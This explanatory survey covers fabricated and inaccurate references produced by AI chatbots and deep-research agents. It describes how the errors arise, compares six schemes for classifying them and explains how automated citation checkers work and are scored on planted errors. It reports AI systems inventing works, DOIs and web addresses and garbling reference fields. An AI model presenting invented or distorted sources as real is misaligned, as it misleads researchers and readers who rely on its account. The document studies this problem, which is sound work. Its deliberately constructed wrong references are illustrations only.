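# Fabricated and inaccurate references from AI deep-research agents: how the errors are defined, checked and counted

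## What a reference contains and how a research agent gets it wrong

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes a question, runs many searches, reads the results and writes a long report with references. Researchers use these agents, along with ordinary chatbots, to survey a field, draft literature reviews and clean up bibliographies. Some of the references these tools produce describe works that do not exist. More often, the work is real but the reference gives the wrong author, title, year, journal or identifier. Other references describe a work correctly, but the work does not support the sentence that cites it. Human authors made many mistakes in reference lists before AI, but they seldom accidentally cited papers that did not exist.

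### One reference, field by field

A paper about this very problem can serve as the example. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had the chatbot write 84 short literature reviews in April 2023 and looked up every work it cited. A full reference to their paper has these fields:

| Field | Value | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | William H. Walters, Esther Isabelle Wilder | Many styles shorten first names to initials |
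| Title | Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT | Also the usual search string |
| Year | 2023 | The paper came out on 7 September |
| Journal | Scientific Reports | For a conference paper, the proceedings go here |
| Volume and issue | 13(1) | |
| Article number | 14045 | Takes the place of page numbers in an online journal |
| DOI | 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5 | A permanent identifier |

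Each field in a reference can be right or wrong on its own. The title and authors identify a paper more than the other fields do, so Walters and Wilder counted a cited work as real if they found a match or near-match on both. They treated a wrong journal name as an error in a reference to a real work. They also point out that when a language model replaces a word in a title with a synonym, even a better one, the title becomes less useful for finding the paper.

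Numbers are even harder to get right. The number 14045 can't be inferred from the paper's subject and doesn't appear in its DOI. A writer, human or machine, has to copy such a number, remember it exactly or guess.

With this many fields, even a small error rate per field can leave many references with at least one mistake. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search enabled, for the records of 931 papers in BibTeX, a text format many scientists use for references. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. If errors had occurred independently across nine fields, only about a fifth of the references would have been fully correct, so the errors tend to cluster in the same references.

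### Identifiers, indexes and archives

The DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent name for a publication. The DOI Foundation, which governs the system, explains how it works in *The Identifier*. A DOI has a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, here 10.1038 and s41598-023-41032-5. "Resolving" a DOI means entering it as a link, which redirects the reader to the object's current location, usually the publisher's page. The publisher can move that page or correct the record behind it without changing the DOI.

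A DOI is very useful for checking a reference, but it is easy to make up one that is partly right. DOIs from the same journal tend to begin the same way, so the first part can be guessed. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, examines an AI-written reference whose DOI begins like that journal's DOIs but leads to no publication. A working DOI can also lead to the wrong paper.

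A bibliographic index is a database of publication records. Crossref, the largest agency that registers DOIs, holds the records that publishers deposit. PubMed covers biomedicine, DBLP covers computer science, and OpenAlex gathers records across all fields. No index is complete. When Rao and Callison-Burch looked up their papers in DBLP, they found most of the AI papers but hardly any of the quantum computing papers, which appear mainly in physics journals. A reference missing from an index may be invented, or the index may not cover that kind of work.

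AI-written reports also cite ordinary web pages, which often disappear. Web archives, the best known being the Wayback Machine, keep dated copies of pages. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, use archived copies to sort dead links. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is stale. If it has none, they classify the address as invented. That classification is reasonable but can be wrong, because the archive has never covered large parts of the web and may have no copy of a page that did exist.

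### From chat model to research agent

Walters and Wilder tested chat models without search. Such a model generates a reference the way it generates any other text, by predicting one likely piece after another based on its training. It may reproduce the reference to a famous paper exactly, because that reference appeared many times in its training data. For an obscure paper, the same process tends to produce text that only looks like a correct reference.

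A search-enabled model is a chat model that can call a web search while it answers. According to *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), it typically makes a single pass, fetching the top few documents and writing its answer within seconds or a few minutes. A deep-research agent works in a repeated loop in which it plans, searches, reads, revises the plan based on what it read and searches again. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to tools that automate research, reports that agents that differ in other ways increasingly use this loop. The distinction between the two kinds has become less clear, though. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, GPT-5 with ordinary web search often ran several queries and drew on dozens of sources for a single reference.

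Suppose someone asks an agent how often early chatbots made up references. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a user guide last updated in September 2026, describes the first steps. The user chooses which sources the agent may use (the open web, certain sites, connected databases) and can change the plan before work starts. The agent then searches, opens pages, and follows or abandons leads. At launch, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gave a running time of 5 to 30 minutes and mentioned hundreds of sources for one report.

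A search turns up the Walters and Wilder paper. The agent may open the journal's page, a copy in a repository, or only a blog post that mentions the study. After going on to other sources, it drafts a sentence about ChatGPT that needs a citation. The reference's seven fields must then be filled in correctly from a page opened many steps earlier.

Systems differ in which component produces the references. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes a lead agent that sends out several search agents in parallel, and a separate agent that handles citations. Some academic search tools don't leave references to the language model. In a 2026 article, the librarian Aaron Tay sketches how tools such as Consensus and Undermind probably work, since their makers do not always publish the details. In his account, the tool fetches records from an index and gives each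 one a tag, and the model cites sources in its answer using only those tags. Ordinary program code then checks that every tag belongs to a fetched record and fills in the references from those records, so the model never writes details such as volume numbers.

Sadeghi and Khajavi, in *Lab Notes*, describe a similar change to a literature-search agent at the research organisation FirstPrinciples. They replaced the model-written reference list with a fixed registry of sources, and say that wholly fabricated references disappeared from their test reports.

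### Where the errors get in

The main suspected cause of these errors is the model's memory. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a common pattern in which a model finds the right paper, then reconstructs the record from its training instead of copying the one it just retrieved. For the example paper, that could mean the correct authors and title with the wrong volume, or a DOI that starts correctly and ends in made-up digits. This explanation fits their finding that the models did best on famous papers and worst on brand-new ones, even with search switched on. It remains an inference because the companies' search tools are closed, and Rao and Callison-Burch say they cannot tell whether any given field came from a page or from memory.

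Copying from a search snippet, the few lines that a search engine shows under each result, can also introduce errors. A snippet may cut off the title or the list of authors, and its date may be the day someone posted the page. Long author lists are more at risk, and a paper with twenty authors can end up listed with three. Rao and Callison-Burch found that missing co-authors were the most common reason a reference passed a check of the first author's name but failed a check of all the names, though nobody knows how many of those incomplete lists came from snippets. Similar date errors occur without a search. Walters and Wilder found that, for older works, ChatGPT often gave the year the text went online.

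An agent can also accurately copy a record that is wrong. Indexes build many of their records automatically from PDF files and other databases, which can introduce mistakes. Tay found that one search tool had exported the title "Cite Unseen" as "Unseen". Rao and Callison-Burch, who drew their sample from OpenAlex, had to exclude papers with conflicting years, as well as editorials that the index listed as research articles.

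Tay does not count such inherited errors as hallucinations, because the fault lies in the source. That seems a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't help a reader who cannot find the paper. Error counts also depend on which record a researcher uses to check the reference, since checking against the same faulty index will miss an error that the publisher's record would reveal.

A reference can also mix details from different versions of a paper. Many papers exist as a preprint (a draft posted before formal publication), a conference paper and a journal article, and each version can have its own year, venue and DOI. Citing the preprint is fine, but combining its year and DOI with the journal's name and volume is an error, because no version of the paper fits that description. Models can also confuse journals with similar names. Rao and Callison-Burch's models wrote *Physical Review A* for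 *Physical Review Letters*, and *JCO Oncology Practice* for the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. In rare cases, a model supplied the record of a different paper.

Naddaf and Quill report a published reference that mixed real and false details. Early in 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited a work of his that he did not recognise. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference placed it in *Nature* and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors traced the reference to a language model's suggestion.

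Web addresses follow visible patterns, such as a site name, a section, a year and a few words from the headline. A model that has just read thirty addresses from one site can therefore produce another that looks right but leads to no page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch hypothesize that research agents invent addresses by blending patterns in this way, and suggest that agents would invent fewer if they could cite only pages they had opened. They cannot confirm either idea without access to the agents' internals. Even a working link may not match the rest of the reference. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) note in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* that the DOI and the link in one AI-written reference may lead to different papers.

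### Three questions about any citation

A reference can be wrong in three ways. A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. A metadata error is a wrong field in a reference to a real work. A citation is unsupported when the work is real but does not support the claim it is cited for. Researchers disagree about exactly where to draw the lines between these errors, especially for references that combine real and invented parts.

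A reference can point to a real work and still describe it wrongly, as Cabanac's preprint shows. A DOI that resolves proves only that some work exists, not necessarily the one in the title. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check references, therefore treats a DOI that belongs to another work as the same kind of error as an invalid one. A plausible description does not prove that the work exists. The invented reference in Naddaf and Quill's feature names researchers who do publish together, a real journal, and a volume number that fits the year. A failed search does not prove that a reference was invented, either. An article in a small regional journal may be missing from every index the checker consults, in which case the reference is unverifiable until someone finds the journal.

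No index records whether a work supports the claim it is cited for, so a person or a program has to read it. Suppose an agent's report states that deep-research agents often invent references, and cites Walters and Wilder. The paper exists and every field of the reference is correct, but the paper doesn't support the claim, because Walters and Wilder tested chat models without search, more than a year before the first deep-research agents appeared. The tag-checking code that Tay describes would accept this citation because the record came from the search. It would also accept a sentence whose content came from a different paper in the same batch. OpenAI accordingly advises users in its guide to review the underlying sources before relying on a report.

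Conversely, a reference with a wrong volume number can still fully support its sentence. Sadeghi and Khajavi check existence and support in separate stages because a single verdict would not show which had failed.

A "hallucination rate" can refer to any one of these failures or to several combined. Hell and colleagues asked three mid-2025 systems (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Flash) for literature on eight research projects in physics and astronomy. Of the references they checked, 3% pointed to no existing work (the fabrication rate) and 64% described real papers but had at least one wrong field, which makes the any-error rate 67%. Hell and colleagues call both kinds of failure "hallucination", but Tay would not use the word for many of the wrong fields. Neither rate measures whether references support the claims they are cited for, because the systems returned lists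 of papers with no claims attached.

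## How classification schemes divide the errors

Hell and colleagues reported error rates of 3% and 67% for the same set of references. The two rates differ only in which errors count, and researchers have defined that in at least six ways. Some classify whole references, while others classify individual fields. They also disagree about how to tell whether a cited work exists, which matters most when a reference mixes real and invented parts.

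### Schemes that sort whole references

Walters and Wilder sorted references in two steps. They first decided whether each work was real by looking for a match or near-match on title and authors, though they do not say how close a near-match has to be. Before calling an article fabricated, they also browsed the journal issue named in the reference and searched the publisher's website. They then checked the references to real works for "substantive" errors, meaning a wrong author, title, date, journal, volume, issue, page number or publisher, or an omission that would make the text hard to find. They counted formatting errors, such as misplaced capital letters, separately.

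Hell and colleagues sort references into three classes. A perfect reference matches the true record in every field they check. A metadata mismatch points to a real paper but gives a wrong title, first author, year, journal, DOI or link. A fabrication points to a paper that does not exist. These classes are close to those of Walters and Wilder, except that Hell and colleagues count mismatches as hallucinations too. They also try to identify each paper by its DOI first. If that fails, they try the link and then a title search.

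Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, grade errors by severity. CiteCheck is a program that looks up each reference and has a language model compare it with the closest record found. Its three labels have these definitions:

- An exact citation identifies a real publication and agrees with its record.
- A minor hallucination refers to a real publication but has one or more wrong fields.
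- A major hallucination matches no sufficiently similar publication, or the closest one is too different to be the work the writer meant.

The details come from the instructions Khajavi and colleagues wrote for the language models in their study. For example, a year off by one or two is a minor error, while a year off by five or more, or an entirely different set of authors, is a major one. The final labels don't always match the instructions. CiteCheck's model scores each reference from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe a score of 2 or 3 as a major issue, such as a citation that describes a different paper. But Khajavi and colleagues tuned the cut-off between major and minor on sample data and set it at 1.25, so a reference that scores 2 is labelled "minor".

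### Schemes that name the kind of error

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorts references that someone else had already judged to be hallucinated. They come from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had flagged them. Ansari uses five types:

- Total fabrication has no overlap with any real scholarly work. The authors, title, venue (the journal or conference) and identifiers are all invented.
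- Partial attribute corruption blends real and invented elements, for example by crediting real authors with a paper they did not write.
- Identifier hijacking attaches a working DOI, link or preprint number to a description of some other paper.
- Semantic hallucination is an invented title that sounds right for the field.
- Placeholder hallucination is unfinished text, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname".

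Ansari gives each reference a primary type, for the feature a reviewer would notice most easily, and a secondary type, for whatever else is wrong. Ansari presents it as a critical finding that every reference failed in more than one way, but this is much less surprising given that the procedure assigned two types to every reference. Ansari also applies the definition of total fabrication more loosely than it is written. Several of the examples name real journals or conferences, and one has a working preprint number.

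Rao and Callison-Burch label each field and give no verdict on the reference as a whole. They use six labels:

| Label | When a field gets it |
|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the true record of any version of the paper |
| Missing | The true record has this field and the reference does not |
| Partially correct | It overlaps meaningfully with the true value |
| Substituted | It comes from a real but wrong source, such as another paper |
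| Fabricated | It has no source that anyone can trace |
| Not applicable | The true record has no such field, for example a volume number for a preprint |

The judge, usually a language model, gives each value that is present but wrong one of three labels. A value that overlaps meaningfully with the true one is partially correct. A value that doesn't, and clearly comes from a different paper, is substituted. Any other wrong value is fabricated. "Fabricated" therefore applies to something much smaller here than it does for Walters and Wilder, such as one page number in a reference to a real paper. The scheme has no label for a work that does not exist, and none was needed because every test item was the record of a real paper.

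Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, have the most detailed scheme of the six. They built it for CiteTracer, another program that checks references, and it has twelve codes in three classes:

| Class | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real | R1 | Exact match |
| Real | R2 | Harmless formatting difference, such as initials or an abbreviated venue |
| Real | R3 | Long author list shortened with "et al." |
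| Potential | P1 | Nickname or alternative spelling of an author's name |
| Potential | P2 | Non-academic source, such as a blog post or code repository |
| Potential | P3 | Volume, pages, publisher or location that no available source confirms or contradicts |
| Hallucinated | H1 | Wrong title |
| Hallucinated | H2 | Wrong author list |
| Hallucinated | H3 | Wrong venue |
| Hallucinated | H4 | Wrong year |
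| Hallucinated | H5 | Identifier that fails or leads to another work |
| Hallucinated | H6 | Volume, pages, publisher or location that contradicts a record |

"Potential" means that a person should look at the reference. It does not mean that the reference is probably wrong.

### One paper, five wrong references

The five references below illustrate the differences. Each is a deliberately wrong version of the reference to Walters and Wilder's 2023 article, and every field is correct except where the table notes a change.

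| Variant | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong year | 2022 in place of 2023 |
| Wrong first author | "Thomas Keller" in place of William H. Walters |
| Paraphrased title | "Invented and inaccurate references in the bibliographies ChatGPT writes" |
| Another paper's DOI | 10.1038/s41537-023-00379-4 |
| Invented title | "Ghost references in student essays: a ten-year comparison", with the real authors, journal and year but no volume, article number or DOI |

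The DOI in the fourth variant is real. It belongs to an editorial on a similar subject, Emsley's *ChatGPT* (2023). The published rules give these results:

| Scheme | Wrong year | Wrong first author | Paraphrased title | Another paper's DOI | Invented title | Which are hallucinated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Real, with an error | Probably real, with an error | Probably real, with an error | Real | Fabricated | Invented title |
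| Hell and colleagues | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch | Fabrication | All five |
| Khajavi and colleagues | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor or major | Major | All five |
| Ansari | Partial corruption | Partial corruption | Partial corruption | Identifier hijacking | Partial corruption or semantic hallucination | All five |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Year partially correct | Authors partially correct | Title partially correct | DOI substituted | Title fabricated, other fields missing | All five |
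| Li and colleagues | H4 | H2 | H1 | H5 | H1 | All five |

Several of these cells depend on judgement. Under Walters and Wilder's rule, the wrong first author and the paraphrased title are errors in a real reference only if the checker accepts them as near-matches. A stricter checker could call either reference fabricated. The wrong DOI might not count as an error, because Walters and Wilder recorded whether links worked separately from the substantive errors.

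Hell and colleagues' check starts from the DOI, so the wrong DOI would lead it to compare the reference with Emsley's editorial and find that the title, first author and journal all disagree. It would correctly label the reference a "mismatch", but it would list those three fields as wrong when they are correct. Under Khajavi and colleagues' main definition, the same reference is a minor hallucination, because an altered DOI is listed among the minor errors. Under the rubric they gave to the chatbots they compared with CiteCheck, it is a major one, because a mismatch between description and identifier belongs to the worst class.

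The invented title fits two of Ansari's types. Crediting real authors with a paper they did not write is partial corruption under Ansari's definition. But Ansari classifies a very similar reference, a nonexistent 2023 article credited to someone who may be the researcher Neel Nanda, as a semantic hallucination.

### What the designs leave out

Li and colleagues' scheme puts a year that is off by one in the same top class as a title that nobody ever published. Their reason is practical. Each code identifies the field at fault, so an author knows what to correct. This works well for the wrong year, but if the work doesn't exist, the author has to delete the reference or find another source. Li and colleagues themselves write that hallucinated citations may call for correction, rejection or an admission of uncertainty, yet their "hallucinated" class combines citations that need correction with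 those that need rejection.

The codes also don't separate real papers cited with errors from invented ones. H1 covers everything from one swapped word in a title to a completely invented title, and no code means "this work does not exist". This is probably because Li and colleagues made their test references by altering the records of real papers, so every error had a corresponding true value. The number of codes can't show whether a work exists either. Fabricated references do tend to have several errors, and among references that conference chairs had rejected as fabricated, those CiteTracer detected averaged 2.24 codes each. But a reference to a real paper with the wrong year and page number also gets two codes.

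Rao and Callison-Burch have good reason to separate fabricated values from substituted ones. A fabricated value suggests that the model generated it without a source, while a value from another paper suggests that the model retrieved the wrong record. Better search might prevent substitutions but do little about fabrications.

The line between substitution and fabrication is hard to draw one field at a time, though. In one of their examples, they asked GPT-5 for a 2016 paper on a urinary-tract cancer, and it returned the record of a different 2016 article by the same first author. The title, journal and DOI were labelled "substituted". The volume, issue and page numbers matched the same wrong article but were labelled "fabricated", presumably because a number like "23" doesn't clearly belong to any paper. One retrieval mistake was thus recorded as three substitutions and three fabrications.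 In another example, Gemini 3 Flash gave pages 539–547 for a paper on pages 548–556. This was also labelled "fabricated", but the wrong range ends one page before the right one begins, so it could belong to the preceding paper in the journal. A count of numbers labelled "fabricated" is therefore weak evidence that a model made them up.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

The narrow view reserves "hallucinated" for references to works that do not exist. Tay calls these ghost references, and would not include a real paper with a slightly wrong year. The strongest argument for this view is that if the word covered every wrong field, a researcher who exported a faulty record from Google Scholar could look guilty of the same offence as one who cited a nonexistent paper. Tay reports that arXiv, the largest preprint server in physics and computer science, may ban authors for a year if a paper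 contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output, and that it gives hallucinated references as an example.

A finished reference rarely shows where its errors came from. A wrong year may come from a faulty index, which Tay would excuse, or from a model that had the correct record but did not use it. Tay's usage is also broader than it first appears. Tay counts a reference as a ghost if it combines real-looking authors, titles and DOIs into a false reference. Tay also lists, under a heading about types of hallucination, real papers cited for claims they do not support, an error that none of the six schemes is designed to measure.

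Both Hell and colleagues and Li and colleagues take the broad view, which also counts a wrong field in a real reference as a hallucination. Li and colleagues argue that citations are factual claims whose fields anyone should be able to check against outside records. Making up a plausible volume number is much the same as making up a plausible title. The narrow definition would also give a perfect score to a model that named only real papers but got every DOI wrong, even though its references would be of little use to someone trying to find those papers.

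One objection to the broad view is that the two kinds of error do very different amounts of harm. A reader can usually find a paper despite a wrong volume number, but nobody can find a paper that was never written, and the claim that cites it is left without that evidence. Ansari, who argues strongly against treating false citations as harmless, makes an exception for typing errors because a reader can identify the source even when "Smith" is misspelt. Another objection is that, under the broad view, the hallucination rate can only rise as a study checks more fields. Two teams could examine the same references and report different rates just because one of them also checked page numbers.

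Emsley, the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, rejects the word "hallucination" for errors in AI-generated references. Emsley had asked ChatGPT for literature on the thalamus, a brain region, in connection with antipsychotic treatment, and received five references. The first was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus. Three of the other four could not be found, and their DOIs led to unrelated publications. Emsley argues that a hallucination is a false perception, and that these errors involved no perception of that kind. Emsley prefers two terms from the US government's definition of research misconduct. Fabrication means making up data or results, and falsification means changing or omitting them so that the research record is inaccurate.

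These terms separate invention from distortion, roughly as Walters and Wilder do, and they don't make the problem sound like an illness of the software. But they come from rules about human misconduct and suggest an intent that nobody has shown a chatbot to have. Emsley concedes this and suggests "confabulation" for anyone who assumes there was no malice. The same concern applies to people who use these tools, and Li and colleagues warn against treating a reference error as proof of deliberate misconduct.

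"Fabrication" has become a common name for references to nonexistent works, but none of the six schemes uses "falsification" for wrong fields. The choice of word matters less when a study publishes separate counts, as Hell and colleagues do, because readers can then apply their own definition. They can't do that when a study publishes only a combined rate.

### Hybrid references

The narrow view needs a clear test of whether a work exists, and hybrid references make that difficult. Suppose the invented title from the example, "Ghost references in student essays", came with the real DOI of Walters and Wilder's paper. By Walters and Wilder's rule it is fabricated, since no work by these authors has a title like it. By Hell and colleagues' rule it is a real paper with a wrong title, because the DOI works and the first author, year and journal match. Khajavi and colleagues side with Walters and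 Wilder, instructing that a matching link does not make a citation correct if its title is about something else.

Each team uses a different part of the reference to identify the cited work. The title and authors together seem a better test than the DOI because they show which work the writer meant. There is still a case for starting with the DOI, since a reader who clicks on it will reach a real paper.

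The choice could change Hell and colleagues' results. Among the mismatches they could compare field by field, 54 had a different title, first author, year and journal from the record. Some of these may be real papers cited with the wrong DOI, and others may be invented papers cited with a real paper's DOI. If all 54 were invented, the fabrication rate would be 12% instead of 3%.

Another approach is to count a reference as hallucinated only if enough of its fields are wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues that set the threshold at two of three fields: title, first author and year. The "Ghost references" variant would not count, because only one of these fields differs from the real 2023 paper. A reference with the wrong first author and year would count as hallucinated even if its title, journal and DOI were right and any reader could find the paper.

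### Incomplete references and multiple versions

Not every scheme distinguishes a missing field from a wrong one. Walters and Wilder count a wrong publisher as a substantive error and a missing one as a formatting error. Rao and Callison-Burch give missing fields their own label, but still don't count a reference with a missing field as fully correct. They also describe a scheme by Stefan Szeider that separates incomplete records from corrupted ones. Hell and colleagues count a real paper as a mismatch if they can find it only by its title, even if the reference's only fault is that its DOI and link don't work.

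An unfinished reference can also look invented when the work it cites is real. Ansari's placeholder type includes the phrase "To appear", which researchers routinely write about papers that a journal has accepted but not yet published. "Firstname Lastname" is much stronger evidence of carelessness, since no author would write it on purpose, but it shows only that nobody finished the reference.

A paper with several versions can have more than one correct record. Rao and Callison-Burch accept a field if it matches any version they have on record, so citing the preprint isn't counted as an error. Taken literally, this rule also allows a reference to mix the preprint's year with the journal's volume number. Their definition of "substituted" includes a value from the wrong version, but a field that matches any recorded version already counts as correct.

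They also had trouble with preprint DOIs. When the record listed only the published paper's DOI, the language model that judged doubtful fields tended to label a preprint DOI as substituted. The person who rechecked a sample called it partially correct, which seems more sensible because both DOIs lead to versions of the same work. Under Khajavi and colleagues' even stricter rubric for chatbots, a link to another copy of the right paper can be a minor hallucination.

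Titles can change between versions too. Tay calls this "version-title drift" and found it to be the most common reason a checking tool flagged real references as highly doubtful. The year often changes as well, which makes a one-year error particularly hard to classify. Rao and Callison-Burch treat a year that is off by one because of a publication delay as partially correct, while Li and colleagues count any wrong year as a hallucination.

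### Shortened author lists

Many citation styles let a writer shorten a long author list to the first name or two and "et al." Khajavi and colleagues accept this, and Li and colleagues give it a code in the "real" class. However, Li and colleagues call the author list hallucinated if it drops an author without adding "et al." or puts the right authors in the wrong order. It is reasonable to treat omissions with and without "et al." differently, since the term shows that names are missing, but leaving it out can move a reference from the best class to the worst.

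Hell and colleagues check only the first author, so they would not notice the missing one. Rao and Callison-Burch's main count compares only the first author's surname, so a shortened list also passes as correct. Under their instructions for doubtful fields, the same list would be partially correct, but a list with the right first author never reaches that stage. A reference that credits the 2023 paper to Walters alone therefore counts as perfect in two of the schemes and as a hallucination in a third.

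Names also have legitimate variants. Li and colleagues assign the use of "Kate" for "Katherine" to the "potential" class, because bibliographic records often don't show that the two names belong to the same person. A strict letter-by-letter comparison would flag the nickname as an error.

### Sources that no index lists

Deep-research agents cite many blog posts, company announcements and code repositories, which bibliographic indexes mostly leave out. Li and colleagues put clearly non-academic sources in the "potential" class without judging whether the details are right, and they left such sources out of their main test. Khajavi and colleagues tell the chatbots with web search to treat any citation they cannot verify as a fabrication. A genuine blog post that has since gone offline would need a human check under the first rule and would count as a major hallucination under the second. The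 first rule is safer for reports that rely heavily on the web, but it requires a lot of human checking.

Walters and Wilder avoided much of this problem by searching the open web themselves as well as the indexes. Their task was easier because nearly all of the 636 works they checked were scholarly, and only 16 were websites.

Gaps in the indexes affect academic papers too. Suppose a model makes up a volume number for a real conference paper. If an index records the true volume, Li and colleagues code the reference as H6 and call it "hallucinated". If no index records a volume, they code it as P3 and call it "potential", but the code would change to H6 if an index later added the true volume. They explain that the two codes reflect the available evidence, not whether the number is right. They created all the P3 examples in their test by making up values that no index could confirm or contradict.

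## How automated checkers work and how they perform on planted errors

CiteTracer codes a made-up volume number as P3 or H6 depending on what its search finds. Nearly every verdict from an automated checker depends on search results in this way, because a program can only look for a record of a work and compare it with the reference, not test directly whether the work exists.

### From reference to verdict

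Suppose a manuscript cites Walters and Wilder's 2023 article correctly except that it gives the year as 2022. Li and colleagues designed CiteTracer to check such a reference in four steps. It reads the fields, searches for candidate records, compares them with the reference and assigns a code.

References are easy for a program to read when the manuscript comes with its BibTeX file, which labels each field. In a PDF, a reference is a few lines of text, and the program has to work out where the authors end and the title begins. CiteTracer uses one model to find and transcribe each reference. A second model uses the transcription and an image of that part of the page to correct misread characters and join references split across columns or pages. CiteTracer still wrongly called 69 of 1,015 sound references hallucinated when it worked from PDFs, compared with 34 of 1,023 when it worked from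 BibTeX.

CiteTracer searches in stages, starting with the sources that take the fewest resources to query. It first checks a stored copy of DBLP and the references it has already verified. It then follows any DOI or link in the reference, queries eight indexes at once (including Crossref, PubMed and OpenAlex), and finally searches the open web. It stops as soon as it has enough evidence to call the reference real. Otherwise it goes through every stage, because a later source might still confirm the reference. The reference with the wrong year would therefore go through every stage, even though its DOI leads to the right record.

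CiteCheck, the program by Khajavi and colleagues, also searches in stages, and the extra work shows up in its timings. Its search took 6.3 seconds on average for a correct reference and 13.0 seconds for a fabricated one. CiteCheck keeps a candidate only if its title is close enough to the cited title. To measure closeness, it counts the single-character edits that turn one title into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer title)

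The faulty export that Tay found shortened "Cite Unseen" to "Unseen". That deletes five of the title's 11 characters, so the match scores 100 × (1 − 5/11), or about 55. One missing word lowers the score much less when the title is long.

*CiteAudit* describes a checker that reads the top five Google results in full and searches Google Scholar only if those results don't confirm the reference.

CiteTracer standardizes fields before comparing them. It ignores capitals and punctuation, formats DOIs and page ranges uniformly, and expands known abbreviations, so "Sci. Rep." can match "Scientific Reports". It then marks each field as matching, mismatched or missing. If every field in the reference matches a single record, CiteTracer accepts the reference without using a language model. Fixed rules like these settled 62% of the references in the BibTeX test.

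Rules alone are too strict for the rest. When *CiteAudit* replaced its language-model judge with exact text comparison, the program still caught every bad reference in a set from real manuscripts, but fewer than a quarter of its flags were correct. Abbreviations and small typing errors caused the false flags.

In CiteTracer, a language model therefore examines any remaining differences, and one of three specialised judges decides. One judge handles harmless variations, another handles plausible but uncertain cases, and the third handles contradictions and missing evidence, including the reference with the wrong year.

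CiteCheck scores the reference against the best candidate, and a score of 7.25 or more out of 10 counts as "exact". A second model reviews suspicious cases in which a link leads to a real paper with a very different title. The checker in *CiteAudit* answers only yes or no. It is instructed to require a word-for-word title match and broad agreement on the authors, but to allow reasonable differences in venue and year. It would probably accept the 2022 reference.

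### When the search finds nothing

A reference that a checker fails to match may still be real. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examines unmatched references from AI survey papers. Of these, 5.1% were entirely invented, and 78.5% were real papers whose details the software had garbled while extracting text from the PDF. The software had probably also cut some valid DOIs short, leaving fragments such as "10.48550/ar" that looked like invented identifiers.

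A second search often finds references that the first missed. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, 904 unmatched references appeared to cite venues in that field. A further check found title matches for all but 239, and reviewers searched by hand for those still in doubt before calling any hallucinated.

The database may also fail to respond. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a checker on the AtomGPT website that relies on a single index, Semantic Scholar, which limits how often programs can query it. When Semantic Scholar returns nothing, a real paper gets a score of zero, as a fabricated one would.

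A failed search is stronger evidence of fabrication when the search would probably have found a real work. A 2024 paper from a large machine-learning conference should be in several indexes, so its absence from all of them is strong evidence that it was fabricated. A 1987 report by a regional museum may not be in any of them even if it exists, so failing to find it proves very little. Checkers need an "unverifiable" label for such cases, because otherwise they have to label the report "fake" on weak evidence or "real" without having found it.

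None of the three main checkers has a separate category for scholarly works whose existence it can't confirm. CiteAudit's verdict is binary, and CiteCheck's "major hallucination" covers any reference without a sufficiently similar record. CiteTracer has a "potential" class, but for scholarly works it covers only minor doubts about papers that the program did find. If the program finds no evidence of an academic work, it sends the reference to the "hallucinated" judge, although this is the kind of doubt most likely to lead to a false accusation.

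Some citation checkers abstain when they can't verify a reference. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for these tools, a program called bibtex-updater gives no firm verdict on 12–14% of references. The benchmark's detection rate counts an abstention as an acceptance, so abstaining on a fabricated reference lowers the score. This is a fair way to measure detection, but it understates how useful abstentions are, because an editor who sees "could not verify" still knows to check the reference.

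A search for an invented work can also return a real publication. Khajavi and colleagues tested CiteCheck's search on 982 references, 326 of which were completely invented, and it returned nothing for only 195. The search therefore returned real publications for at least 131 of the invented references, and the later steps had to reject these matches.

### How researchers plant errors

To score a checker, researchers need references whose errors they already know. They usually collect references to real papers and add errors to some of the references.

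Li and colleagues started with records from 50 recent papers in machine learning and computer science. For each type of error, a language model proposed a false value for the chosen field, and ordinary code kept the other fields unchanged. After quality checks, 2,450 of 3,100 test references remained. Of these, 1,156 contain an error from the "hallucinated" class, 271 belong to the uncertain "potential" class, and 1,023 are sound.

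Khajavi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini alter references to physics papers. It changed one to three details in 300 references and turned another 326 into references to nonexistent papers, while 356 were left unchanged. *CiteAudit* combines 3,586 correct references with 2,500 altered ones, of which 1,000 have a wrong title, 1,000 have wrong authors, and 500 have a wrong venue, year or identifier.

### Scores on planted errors

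Li and colleagues report F1, a score that combines precision (the share of a checker's flags that are right) with recall (the share of the errors that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

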